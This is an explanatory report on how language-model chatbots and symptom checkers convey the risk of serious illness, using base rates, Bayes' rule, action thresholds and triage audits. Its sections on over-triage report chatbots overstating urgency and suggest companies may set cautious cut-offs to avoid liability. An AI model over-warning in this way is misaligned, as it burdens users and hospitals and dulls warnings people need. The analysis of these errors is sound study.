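# Base rates and worst cases: how language models communicate the risk of serious illness

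## What is the difference between the likely case and the worst case?

Many people who feel unwell now describe their symptoms to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, either before seeing a doctor or instead of seeing one. They usually want to know whether to worry. Someone might write, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" Most dizziness comes from something harmless or treatable, such as an inner-ear disorder, a skipped meal or standing up too fast. Occasionally it comes from a stroke, and then every hour of delay can do permanent damage. A chatbot could focus on the common causes and advise the person to sit down, drink some water and see how it goes, or it could focus on stroke and advise them to call an ambulance. Both replies rest on true medical facts, but at least one of them is bad advice for any given person.

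Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, put this exact question to ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026. The reply began with self-care (sit or lie down, sip water, eat something light), then listed a dozen accompanying symptoms that would call for 911, then gave the common causes. Only at the end did it ask whether the room was spinning, whether the person had eaten, and whether they could walk steadily. Read literally, it also told anyone whose dizziness was "new/severe" to call 911, which must cover a large share of the people who would ask. Hua and colleagues think the model should have asked its questions first, with a brief safety precaution, because the message contained too little information. If the person then mentioned weakness on one side of the body, they would need an ambulance. If they had skipped lunch and felt fine soon afterwards, with no danger signs, self-care advice might be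 enough.

### How many people ask

About a quarter of American adults take questions of this kind to a chatbot. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Some 27% had looked up symptoms or general information about a condition, and 16% had wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor or seek care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports similar results from a June Pew Research Center survey with somewhat different wording. It found that 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In a later poll by KFF (2026), 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

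*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health-related conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's chatbot in January 2026, so its findings don't depend on what people remember and admit to, as survey results do. Questions about symptoms and similar worries made up 10.9% of the conversations, and questions about an existing condition and its care made up another 8.0%, so nearly one in five was personal. The true share is probably higher, because the software that sorted the conversations put ambiguous ones under general information. One in seven of the personal questions concerned somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent, and the person typing may not know the answer when a chatbot asks whether an arm feels numb. Symptom questions also became more common in the evening and at night, when most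 doctors' surgeries are shut.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports the largest figure, with more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT healthcare questions. This is the company's own count, and it includes questions about insurance and billing as well as symptoms.

These numbers don't measure what people did after reading the reply, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues had no way to find out. The March poll by KFF gives a partial answer. It found that 58% of adults who had used AI for advice about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the others may have received no further advice after the chatbot's reply.

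### Base rates and red flags

The likely case is whatever usually causes the symptom in people like the one asking. Identifying it requires base rates, which measure how common each condition is among such people before the details of the case are considered. The worst case is the most serious condition that the symptoms could plausibly indicate, even if it is improbable. The definition is limited to plausible conditions because almost any symptom can in principle be the first sign of something terrible, and a reply that listed every such possibility would not be helpful.

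A base rate depends on who counts as similar to the person asking. According to *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*, a literature review, stroke accounts for 3.2–5.5% of patients who come to emergency departments with acute dizziness or vertigo. In studies that gave every such patient an MRI scan, the figure was 24%. Scans pick up strokes that a bedside examination misses, which probably explains part of the gap, though hospitals that scan everyone may also see sicker patients. Strokes are presumably rarer among people typing a question into a phone at home, because many people with mild dizziness never go to a hospital.

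In the same review, between 47% and 75% of patients with a posterior circulation stroke, one that affects the back of the brain, have dizziness or vertigo. Among people who are dizzy, even in an emergency department, the usual estimates of the share who have had a stroke are roughly a tenth of that or less. A worried reader who confuses the two figures could think that dizziness makes a stroke about as likely as not.

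A red flag is a symptom or finding that makes a dangerous condition much more likely, so it can move a person from the likely case towards the worst one. For someone with dizziness, slurred speech and weakness on one side are both red flags. In an example from OpenAI's report, a woman in San Francisco told ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision, which the family in Indonesia had put down to fatigue. ChatGPT raised the possibility of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, found it alarming and went to hospital. Fatigue is a very common complaint, but it is a poor explanation for sudden loss of vision. OpenAI selected this success story itself, and it doesn't show how often such warnings turn out to be right.

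The absence of red flags is only partly reassuring. Doctors call dizziness isolated when the patient has no weak limb, drooping face or slurred speech. The meta-analysis *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke* explains that doctors easily mistake a stroke in these patients for a harmless inner-ear disorder, which delays treatments that reopen the blocked vessel. Published estimates of how often isolated dizziness is a stroke range from 0.7% to 13.9%, so it is hard to quote a single number.

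### Combining the two with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the piece of arithmetic that combines a base rate with the details of a case. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the evidence is among people who have the condition, divided by how common it is among people who don't.

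Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious condition affects 1 in 1,000 of the people who ask a chatbot about their health, and that a certain symptom is 20 times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. Before a person mentions the symptom, their odds of having the condition are 1 to 999. Once they report it, the odds are 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20 / (20 + 999), or about 2%.

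Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100,000 people who ask, 100 have the serious condition and 99,900 do not. If the symptom occurs in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, then 20 people with the condition and 999 people without it report the symptom. Of those 1,019 people, 20 have the condition, or about 2%. The answer would be the same if the symptom occurred in 60% and 3% of the groups, because for a given base rate only the ratio between the two percentages matters.

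That 2% is roughly a twentyfold rise from a starting point of 0.1%, but it also leaves a 98% chance that the person does not have the condition. A reply could truthfully report either fact on its own. The two facts are arithmetically consistent, but a frightened reader may well hear the first as "you are in danger" and the second as "go back to bed".

Further details change the odds in the same way. If the person in the example also reports a red flag with a likelihood ratio of 30, the odds become 600 to 999, a probability of about 38%. If they instead give an answer that is only a fifth as common among the seriously ill as among other people, the odds fall to 4 to 999, or 0.4%. The second ratio has to hold among people who already have the first symptom, so symptoms that tend to occur together count for less than their separate ratios would suggest. A good question can be more useful than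 a long list of causes because the answer can raise or lower the probability substantially.

How common the condition is in the group matters just as much. If 1 person in 50 has it, the same symptom, with the same ratio of 20, raises the probability to 29%. A chatbot that has correctly learned what the symptom means in an emergency department could still be badly wrong about a healthy 25-year-old at home.

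*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes base rate neglect, people's tendency to give base rates too little weight when estimating a probability. In its example, about 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease, because a positive result raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99. Physicians often make this mistake too, and answer 80%.

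A reply may be falsely reassuring because it considers only the base rate. This mistake gets less attention than the opposite one, in which a reply is alarming because it neglects the base rate. For example, someone who knows that dizziness is usually harmless can hold on to that fact even after hearing that the patient also has a weak arm.

### Triage and its two errors

Triage is deciding how soon, and where, someone needs care. The result is a triage level, an urgency category such as home care, a routine visit, a visit within 24 to 48 hours, or the emergency department now. The right level depends on both the probability of serious illness and the action threshold, which is the probability above which the benefits of seeking urgent care outweigh the drawbacks. A 2% chance of serious illness justifies going to the emergency department now only if it is above that threshold.

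Researchers usually test triage with vignettes, which are short written cases such as "A 58-year-old man has been dizzy since this morning and keeps dropping his cup from his left hand." Clinicians usually give each vignette a reference label, the triage level that the study counts as correct. For this man, it would be the emergency department now. If a chatbot advises him to see his doctor next week, it under-triages him, because its advice is less urgent than the reference label. If a woman's dizziness passed as soon as she ate lunch and her label is home care, a chatbot that sends her to the emergency department over-triages her.

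A reference label is a judgement about what to do on the information given, so it can be right even when the worst case turns out not to be true. The man with the cup may have nothing worse than a migraine, but he should still have sought care. Advice to stay at home with a stroke is bad even if the person happens to recover. Clinicians can also disagree about a label, so a chatbot that differs from the reference is not always wrong.

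Under-triage does harm because treatment comes late or never. Over-triage is often safer for one person on one evening, but that person loses time and money and has a bad night. Hua and colleagues point out that it also adds avoidable demand to emergency departments, where crowding is associated with delays and worse outcomes for other patients. They compare it to hospital alarms and prescribing software, where staff who get too many low-value alerts start to override them. People who see a stroke warning under every question about a headache will probably learn to skip it.

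### Three things a reply can get wrong

A reply to the dizzy person can misjudge the probability of serious illness, recommend the wrong action, or word either one badly, and it can make one of these errors without the others. A chatbot might put the chance of stroke at 30% when it is really 5%, and still be right to send the person to hospital, because a 5% chance of stroke is high enough to justify going. It might estimate 5% correctly and then suggest waiting until Monday. Or it might get both the number and the action right but write "this is probably nothing, but it could be serious, so consider getting checked", which one reader will take as permission to go to sleep and another as a reason to call an ambulance.

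The ChatGPT-5.5 reply about dizziness is mostly a case of the last kind. Hua and colleagues accept that its medical content is relevant, but they argue that a lay reader, especially one who is dizzy at the time, would struggle to pick out the next step. They cite a national literacy survey in which only 12% of American adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic skills or less.

Discrimination and calibration help to describe errors in probabilities and triage levels across many cases. Discrimination is how well a model ranks more urgent cases above less urgent ones. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the event happens or, for urgency levels, how closely its cut-offs match those of the reference. A chatbot that recommended care one level too urgent wherever a higher level existed could rank most cases in the right order and still send many people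 to hospital unnecessarily. One that told every dizzy person their risk was 5% might be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but it would not help the man with the cup, because it would give him the same estimate as everyone else.

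## When should someone seek urgent care for something unlikely?

"You are probably fine" and "go to hospital now" can both be right for the same person. The first describes how likely serious illness is, but the decision to go also depends on how much harm a needed visit would prevent compared with the trouble and expense of an unneeded one. When the harm prevented would be much greater, a small probability of serious illness is enough to justify going.

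### The threshold formula

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this trade-off into a formula. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, they first described it in 1975 as the probability of disease at which a clinician with no further test available is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. Going to an emergency department is a similar decision.

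Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the two quantities involved. Applied to urgent care, the benefit B is how much better off someone with an emergency is for going now. The harm H is how much worse off someone without an emergency is for going. If p is the probability of an emergency, going is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

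p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the chance of an emergency above which someone should seek urgent care. If a needed visit does 99 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose 100 people each have a 2% chance of an emergency. If they all go, two gain 99 units each and 98 lose one unit each, a total gain of 198 against a loss of 98. They should go, even though each is very probably fine. At a chance of 0.5%, one person in 200 gains 99 units and the other 199 lose one each, so people at that level of risk should stay at home.

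It is easy to misread B as the badness of the illness. A slow-growing cancer may be fatal, but a night in an emergency department does little for it, so B is small for that visit and an appointment next week makes more sense. Djulbegovic and colleagues split the threshold into parts that make this explicit:

threshold = (w × h) / (r × m)

Here m is the harm the untreated illness would do, r is the share of that harm that treatment prevents, h is the harm of the treatment, and w is how heavily the patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the illness. Someone who weighs the harm of treatment twice as heavily has a threshold twice as high. Two people with identical symptoms can therefore reasonably choose differently if one faces a large bill and the other lost a parent to a stroke.

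The ratio of 1 to 99 is only an illustration. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that clinicians have no agreed method for finding the right threshold, even in well-studied diseases. One estimate for suspected tuberculosis put the benefit of drug treatment at about 36 times the harm, which gives a threshold of 2.7%. In *Rational decision making in medicine*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017) object that this is hardly rational, because most people treated at that threshold would not have tuberculosis. But H already includes the harm to those people, so their number alone doesn't refute the formula. The objection is stronger if H leaves something out, such as clinic time that other patients needed. In the same example, the threshold rose to between 20% and 60% when the researchers took regret into account.

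### A low base rate among 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 1,000 of them have an emergency. The chatbot sends 950 of those to hospital and misses 50. The usefulness of its warnings then depends mostly on what it tells the other 99,000 people.

| Share of the 99,000 sent to hospital | People sent without an emergency | Total sent | Share of those sent who have an emergency |
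|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39,600 | 40,550 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 10,850 | 8.8% |

Roughly nine in ten of the people that even the stricter chatbot sends to urgent care don't need to go. That is hard to avoid with a base rate of 1%, and it doesn't show that the advice was bad. At the ratio of 1 to 99, the laxer chatbot's 950 needed visits gain 94,050 units, while its unneeded visits lose 39,600.

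The laxer cut-off still compares badly with the stricter one, which finds the same 950 emergencies with 29,700 fewer needless visits. At this ratio, the laxer cut-off would have to catch 300 more emergencies to justify the extra visits, and there are only 50 left that it might catch. A cautious policy can do good overall even when its last increment of caution does harm. Researchers formalise this comparison in a score called net benefit.

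### The case for advising the worst case

Trauma care has some of the best evidence that taking patients to the right hospital prevents irreversible harm. Paramedics decide whether an injured person goes to a specialised trauma centre or the nearest ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had 20% lower mortality in hospital and 25% lower mortality after a year. In *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, 38 of the 254 severely injured patients whom hospitals under-triaged in 2023 died. Nearly all of them were over 64 and had fallen from a low height, and the figures don't show how many a trauma team would have saved.

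This argument fails when people ignore how likely the illness is, because the size of the loss alone would justify sending everyone to hospital every time. It is also weak when getting care quickly makes little difference. *Time to Move On*, a commentary on chest pain by Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019), puts the risk of sudden cardiac death at under 1% in the six months after one common type of heart attack, and extrapolates that to about 0.02% over five days. The figure is a useful check on the instinct that every hour counts, although sudden death isn't the only danger in those five days.

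Another reason for caution is that a chatbot has only what the person typed, and doctors miss heart attacks even when they see the patient in person. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* gives older figures for emergency departments of 4.6% of heart attacks missed in a Canadian study and 2.1% in an American one. Missing details still leave the person's estimated risk at the base rate for people like them, not at the worst case. If that base rate is below the threshold, the missing details are a reason to ask questions. In the benchmark by Hua and colleagues, asking for more information was the correct next step in 286 of 1,059 test rounds.

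Fear of liability also helps explain cautious advice, though it does less to justify it. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, note that missed heart attacks are the leading cause of malpractice claims, and that over 90% of physicians believe doctors order more tests because they fear being sued. A missed emergency can have serious consequences for the adviser, while a needless visit mostly burdens the patient, so an adviser who looks after their own interests will set the threshold for urgent care too low for the patient. Chatbot companies presumably have the same incentive. Whatever the cause, 97.1% of the errors that Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* overstated the urgency.

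### The case against it

The most familiar objection is crowding, but the evidence that crowding harms other patients doesn't measure the harm from one extra visitor with a headache, who may simply wait the longest. One person's decision to go probably has a tiny effect. A chatbot with millions of users could have a large one, because changing its cut-off for recommending urgent care can change the number of visits by tens of thousands, as in the example above.

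Hospitals also harm some of the people they admit. Samuels and colleagues cite an official 2014 US report in which 4% of inpatients caught at least one infection during their stay. They also list falls, false positive tests and unnecessary procedures. These risks belong in H for someone whose chest pain leads to a night on a ward. They matter much less for someone who sees a doctor and goes home after two hours, although that person may still lose a day's pay.

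Better evidence would compare cautious and less cautious advisers directly. *Are more experienced clinicians better able to tolerate uncertainty and manage risks?* describes a study by Pearson and colleagues that did this with doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute chest pain. The patients of risk-seeking doctors were just as likely to be alive after discharge as those of risk-averse doctors, though deaths may have been too rare for a small difference to show. The result may also not apply to chatbots, because these patients had the safeguard of being examined by a doctor.

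The anxiety that urgent care can cause is hard to weigh. Family doctors in Britain know that most people they refer urgently for suspected cancer won't have it. *How GPs communicate the urgent suspected cancer referral pathway to patients* explains that doctors have to balance the anxiety and loss of trust a referral can cause against the danger of a late diagnosis. The anxiety matters, but someone who is already lying awake worrying about a lump may find a definite appointment a relief.

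The worry that people will learn to ignore warnings is based mainly on studies of hospital staff, who see alerts all day. Someone who consults a chatbot three times a year may not react the same way, but someone with health anxiety who consults it every evening might, and would then be less likely to act on an important warning.

### Checking first

Before deciding whether to seek urgent care, people can often find out more easily. For example, someone who uses insulin for diabetes and feels shaky and light-headed can check their glucose with a finger prick in a minute. A low reading points to a cause that sugar usually corrects, while a normal one rules out the most likely explanation and makes the others more worrying.

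*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single threshold with two. When the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. When it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, because the result can't change the decision outside that range.

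Some invented numbers show how wide that middle range can be. Keep the ratio of 1 to 99, and suppose that a check flags 95% of emergencies and 20% of everything else, and costs a twentieth as much as a needless visit. Among 10,000 people with a 1% chance each:

- Sending everyone gains 9,900 units and loses 9,900, for a total of zero.
- Keeping everyone at home also comes to zero.
- Checking first gains 9,405 units from 95 needed visits, loses 1,980 to needless ones and spends 500 on the checks. The total is 6,925.

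The difference between 6,925 and zero is the value of the information. With these figures, checking first is best for anyone whose probability is between about 0.3% and 13%.

Waiting two hours to see what happens is also a kind of check. It costs no money, but it can reduce B, the benefit of care to those who turn out to be ill. If waiting sorts people just as well but halves that benefit, it is better than both going immediately and staying home only when the chance of serious illness is between about 0.4% and 1.5%. Someone with a 5% chance of a stroke should therefore go immediately, whereas a healthy adult with a mild stomach ache and no warning signs can reasonably wait.

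Waiting at home is safer when people know which changes mean they should seek care, because they can leave as soon as they get worse. Doctors use the term safety-netting for telling someone who stays at home which changes should bring them in, and how soon. "Go now if the pain moves to the lower right side or you can't stand up straight, and ring the out-of-hours line if it hasn't eased by nine o'clock" gives the person something to check, whereas "Seek care if symptoms worsen" leaves them to judge the urgency again themselves. Neither instruction helps much if the person lives alone and falls asleep.

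A simple test can also be useless if a normal result would not change the doctor's decision. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) recorded outside hospital detected 76% of cases of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and correctly ruled it out in 88% of other patients. If a patient starts with a 5% risk, about the average for acute chest pain in general practice, a normal ECG lowers it to 1.4%. A doctor whose threshold for referral is 1% should still refer that patient. In the paper's survey of 313 Dutch family doctors, 78% said a normal ECG would not affect their decision.

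### What error rates do human services accept?

American trauma systems aim to under-triage no more than 5% of seriously injured patients and over-triage no more than 35% of those with lesser injuries. Newgard and colleagues explain that the under-triage target is stricter because missing a serious injury leads to deaths. A systematic review found that under-triage was 14% to 34%, well above the target, while over-triage was within its target at 12% to 31%.

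Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, found a much larger gap among 281,268 injured adults in Ontario between 2009 and 2020. Of the severely injured, 63.5% went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Part of this reflects distance, since ambulances were supposed to bypass local hospitals only when a trauma centre was close enough. Only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma centre. But minor injuries were six times as common as severe ones so, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the 100,000 people, these patients made up 52.9% of those arriving there directly.

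When services consider changing a rule, they can also reveal how many false alarms they will accept to catch one severe injury. In *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a Swiss trauma centre calculated that no longer calling its trauma team for every car or truck passenger in a crash would have avoided 257 needless alarms but missed 8 additional severe injuries. The change is worthwhile only if missing one severe injury is less bad than about 32 false alarms.

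For chest pain, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) accepts a 1% to 2% chance that a patient it sends home will have a major cardiac event within 30 days. ACEP also recommends a risk score called HEART, which has a miss rate of 0% to 2% for patients in its low range. Many clinicians want a lower risk. Samuels and colleagues surveyed 126 people at an emergency-medicine conference in 2021 and found that half would accept only 0.01% to 0.1%, while 31% were comfortable with ACEP's range. The sample was small and self-selected, but a survey at the same conference three years earlier had given a similar result.

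These percentages have different denominators. Trauma systems count misses as a share of the seriously injured, whereas the chest-pain figure is a share of the patients sent home. A company could truthfully advertise the laxer chatbot in the table using either kind of miss rate. The chatbot missed 50 of 1,000 emergencies, or 5%, which just meets the trauma target. Those 50 people are also 0.08% of the 59,450 it left at home, a rate that would satisfy many of the conference's most cautious clinicians.

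The miss rate also depends on what researchers count as a miss. Major cardiac events include procedures to open or bypass a narrowed artery, which made up 58% of the events in one study cited by Samuels and colleagues. Weinstock and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old man whose cardiologist schedules a catheter examination for the following week and then has the artery treated. Most people would call that good care, but researchers would have recorded a miss if an emergency department had sent the same man home first.

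About 70% of the Dutch family doctors would accept missing the diagnosis in 0.1% to 1.0% of patients without typical symptoms, and 75% would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each real case. These limits are compatible in principle, but Harskamp and colleagues think clinical judgement alone cannot meet both. Getting the miss rate below 1% would mean referring virtually everyone, while keeping to 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per case would mean a miss rate of 1% to 5%.

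England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), uses an explicit probability threshold for suspected cancer. According to NICE's *Helping GPs make an early diagnosis of cancer*, symptoms with at least a 3% chance of being due to cancer generally justify an urgent referral. Few recommendations in the previous guideline used a threshold below 5%. The threshold is lower for children and young people, which fits the formula if they have more years to lose. NICE has described the 3% figure as a pragmatic consensus, and Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) reconsider it in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*

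### Whose costs count?

In the formula, H and B measure only effects on the patient. A visit also uses staff time and a bed that somebody else might need. If each visit, needed or not, harms other people by an amount K, the threshold becomes (H + K) / (H + B). With H at 1, B at 99 and K at 1, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. Someone with a 1.5% chance of an emergency then has good reason to go, even though staying at home would be better overall once the effects on other people are counted.

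Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale describe this as a conflict between duties to the individual and the good of society, and they doubt that it always has a solution. A doctor with one patient can reasonably put that patient first. A chatbot also talks to one person at a time, but its cut-off works more like a national guideline because it applies to everyone who asks. NICE chose its threshold openly, and one reason it gave was that the lower figure should not overwhelm services. A company that quietly raised its chatbot's threshold to spare hospitals would be rationing care for people who thought they were getting personal advice. If it quietly lowered the threshold to avoid lawsuits, it would be protecting itself by burdening its users and the hospitals. Harskamp and colleagues argue that science cannot settle how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and that people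 outside medicine should help decide.

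## How well did symptom checkers and web searches judge urgency?

Before chatbots, people who wanted to know whether to worry typed their symptoms into a search engine or a symptom checker. Symptom checkers are websites or apps that ask about symptoms and suggest possible diagnoses, a triage level or both. Research on these older tools provides a baseline for language models, which researchers later tested on many of the same cases, but it can't show how good a current chatbot is.

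### Web searches

For *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz (2009) entered common symptoms into Microsoft's search engine and counted how often the pages in the top ten results mentioned particular causes. Among mentions of three causes of headache, 48% were of tension, 26% of caffeine withdrawal and 26% of brain tumours. Yet only about 1 American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a year. For muscle twitches, half of the mentions were of ALS, a fatal nerve disease that about 1 person in 55,000 develops each year. These rates are for the whole population, and people with the symptom presumably have a higher risk, but it is still far below 26% or 50%.

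The number of web pages about an illness is a poor guide to how common it is. People write about diseases because they are dangerous or puzzling, and few people need a long article about headaches caused by skipping coffee. A page about brain tumours will mention headaches because many people with tumours have them, even though very few people with headaches have a tumour.

The ranking of the pages seems to have mattered even more than their number. Brain tumours made up only 3% of the mentions in a sample of 40 million web pages, but 26% of those in the top ten search results. White and Horvitz suggest, but did not test, that worried people click on the frightening results and that search engines then move those results up because they treat clicks as a sign of relevance.

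White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees, and more than three-quarters had at least once assumed that illnesses higher on a page of search results were more likely. About a quarter said that web content had persuaded them to make a doctor's appointment they would not otherwise have made. Of these, 73% said the visit had reassured them that their worries were unjustified. A one-in-four chance of a serious problem would still justify an appointment, though the survey didn't ask what the doctors found.

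White and Horvitz define cyberchondria as an unfounded escalation of concern about common symptoms after reading about them online. They measured how often searches escalated in 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. Their software found that in 5.3% of 11,158 sessions that included a common symptom, the person went on to search for a serious illness or added a word such as "severe". In 7.4%, the person moved on to a common explanation instead. The software missed many escalations, and after checking 250 of the remaining sessions by hand, White and Horvitz estimated that about a third of all sessions contained one. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes sessions in which the person typed the illness before the symptom or together with it. The records also don't show whether people were frightened, were curious or had good reason to look.

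### The 2015 audit

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free symptom checkers with 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources, 15 for each of three triage levels. Two physicians labelled every vignette independently and then discussed their disagreements. Another researcher typed the vignettes into the tools, and the team counted how often the advice matched the label. Most later studies copied this method, which *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes step by step.

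The emergency cases included a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill within hours. The non-emergency cases, for which seeing a family doctor was reasonable, included a middle-ear infection, and the self-care cases included a viral cold.

The tools that gave triage advice chose the right level 57% of the time. They were right in 80% of emergency cases, 55% of non-emergency cases and 33% of self-care cases. Individual tools scored between 33% and 78% overall. Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, later reported that 182 of the 532 pieces of advice were too urgent and 49 were not urgent enough.

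Four of the tools never recommended self-care, so they could not be right about cases that needed only self-care. One of them, iTriage, sent every case to emergency care. It caught every emergency in this test but scored only 33%, because two-thirds of the cases were not emergencies. It also had no discrimination, since it gave the same advice for a cold as for a pulmonary embolism.

### Laypeople on the same cases

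A symptom checker is useful only if it improves on what people would have decided on their own. Schmieding and colleagues therefore rewrote the 45 vignettes in plain language and gave them to 91 American adults, recruited online, who had no medical training. Each participant received $4, plus a $3 bonus for doing at least as well as the average symptom checker.

The participants chose the right level for 60.9% of the cases, against 58% for the tools. Most participants scored higher than ten of the 15 tools. The tools caught 80.6% of emergencies, compared with 67.5% for the participants, but were much worse at recognising when nothing urgent was wrong. They sent 24.7% of the self-care cases to emergency care, while the participants sent 4.1%. Without the four tools that never recommended self-care, the tools' figure was still 18.1%. Overall, the tools over-triaged just over a third of the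 time and the participants just under a quarter.

In *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, a second analysis of the same answers, Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022) found that participants were cautious in deciding whether a case needed professional care but less cautious in deciding whether it was an emergency. Participants recognised 90.5% of the cases that needed professional care, and they also sent more than half of the self-care cases to a professional. But they missed about a third of the emergencies (38% among men and 24% among women). Their typical mistake was to choose a doctor's appointment, both for self-care cases and for emergencies.

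The participants were also sure of themselves in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Someone who is certain their chest pain can wait has little reason to open a symptom checker, so even an excellent tool might not reach the people who most need it. The participants were judging a stranger's symptoms in a survey with a cash bonus, so the results don't show whether people are as confident about their own.

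### Five years later

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, repeated the audit in 2020 with the same 45 vignettes and 22 tools. The median tool was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% in 2015. On that measure, almost nothing had changed. The errors, however, had moved in the opposite direction, as the results for the tools that could recommend self-care show:

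| | 11 tools in 2015 | 17 tools in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergency cases sent to emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Self-care cases recognised | 46% | 46% |
| Over-triage errors for each under-triage error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The 2020 tools raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than 40% of the emergencies, which made them less safe for someone seriously ill. Their assessments were also much closer to laypeople's, so it is unclear how much they could have added to a user's own judgement.

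Overall accuracy can't show whether this change was for the worse, because it counts a missed emergency and a needless visit as equally bad. The action threshold is a better test. Among the same 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have an emergency, the 2015 tools would catch about 218 more emergencies than the 2020 tools if both did as well as they did on the vignettes. They would also send 14,900 to 19,200 more people to emergency care needlessly, depending on how many of the others needed a routine appointment rather than only self-care. That is 68 to 88 needless visits for each extra emergency caught. The more cautious 2015 tools are therefore better if a needed visit does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm, but the 2020 tools are better if it does only 50 times as much.

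Much of the shift may come from new tools replacing old ones, so it doesn't show that developers made their products less cautious. Only eight of the 15 tools that gave triage advice in 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved in overall accuracy. The results may also have been affected by how the cases were entered in 2020, when a single research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, typed in all of them.

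Schmieding and colleagues found that even when a tool's first suggestion was the correct diagnosis, its triage level was wrong 38% of the time, the same figure as in the 2015 audit. In that earlier audit, 52 of 57 such errors were over-triage. A tool could apparently recognise a harmless illness and still send the person to a doctor. Differences between countries' health systems may explain some of these disagreements, but that is less plausible when the question is whether something is an emergency.

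### Why the published ranges can't be ranked

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage advice. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90% for individual symptom checkers and from 57.8% to 76% for language models, mostly early ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Average accuracy for laypeople ranged from 47.3% to 62.4%. These ranges overlap, and by themselves they don't show that language models are the most accurate.

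A tool's score depends on the mix of cases in the test. A tool that correctly classifies 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases and 33% of self-care cases, like the average tool in 2015, scores 56% when there are equal numbers of each. If 80% of the cases are emergencies and the rest are evenly divided, the same tool scores 73%. If 80% are self-care cases, it scores 40%. In the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, one product, Symptomate, scored 11.5% in one test and 77.8% in another.

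Studies also differ in how many triage levels they use, and choosing among four is harder than choosing between two. Some studies used labels from a panel of physicians, and others used labels from one triage nurse. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, point out that self-triage has no gold standard and different professionals would send the same patient to different places.

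Textbook vignettes are also clearer than people's descriptions of their own illnesses, which probably raises all the scores. Kopka and colleagues judged that 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often the choice of cases. The original 45 vignettes have been public since 2015, so developers may have tuned their symptom checkers on them, and language models' training data may include them.

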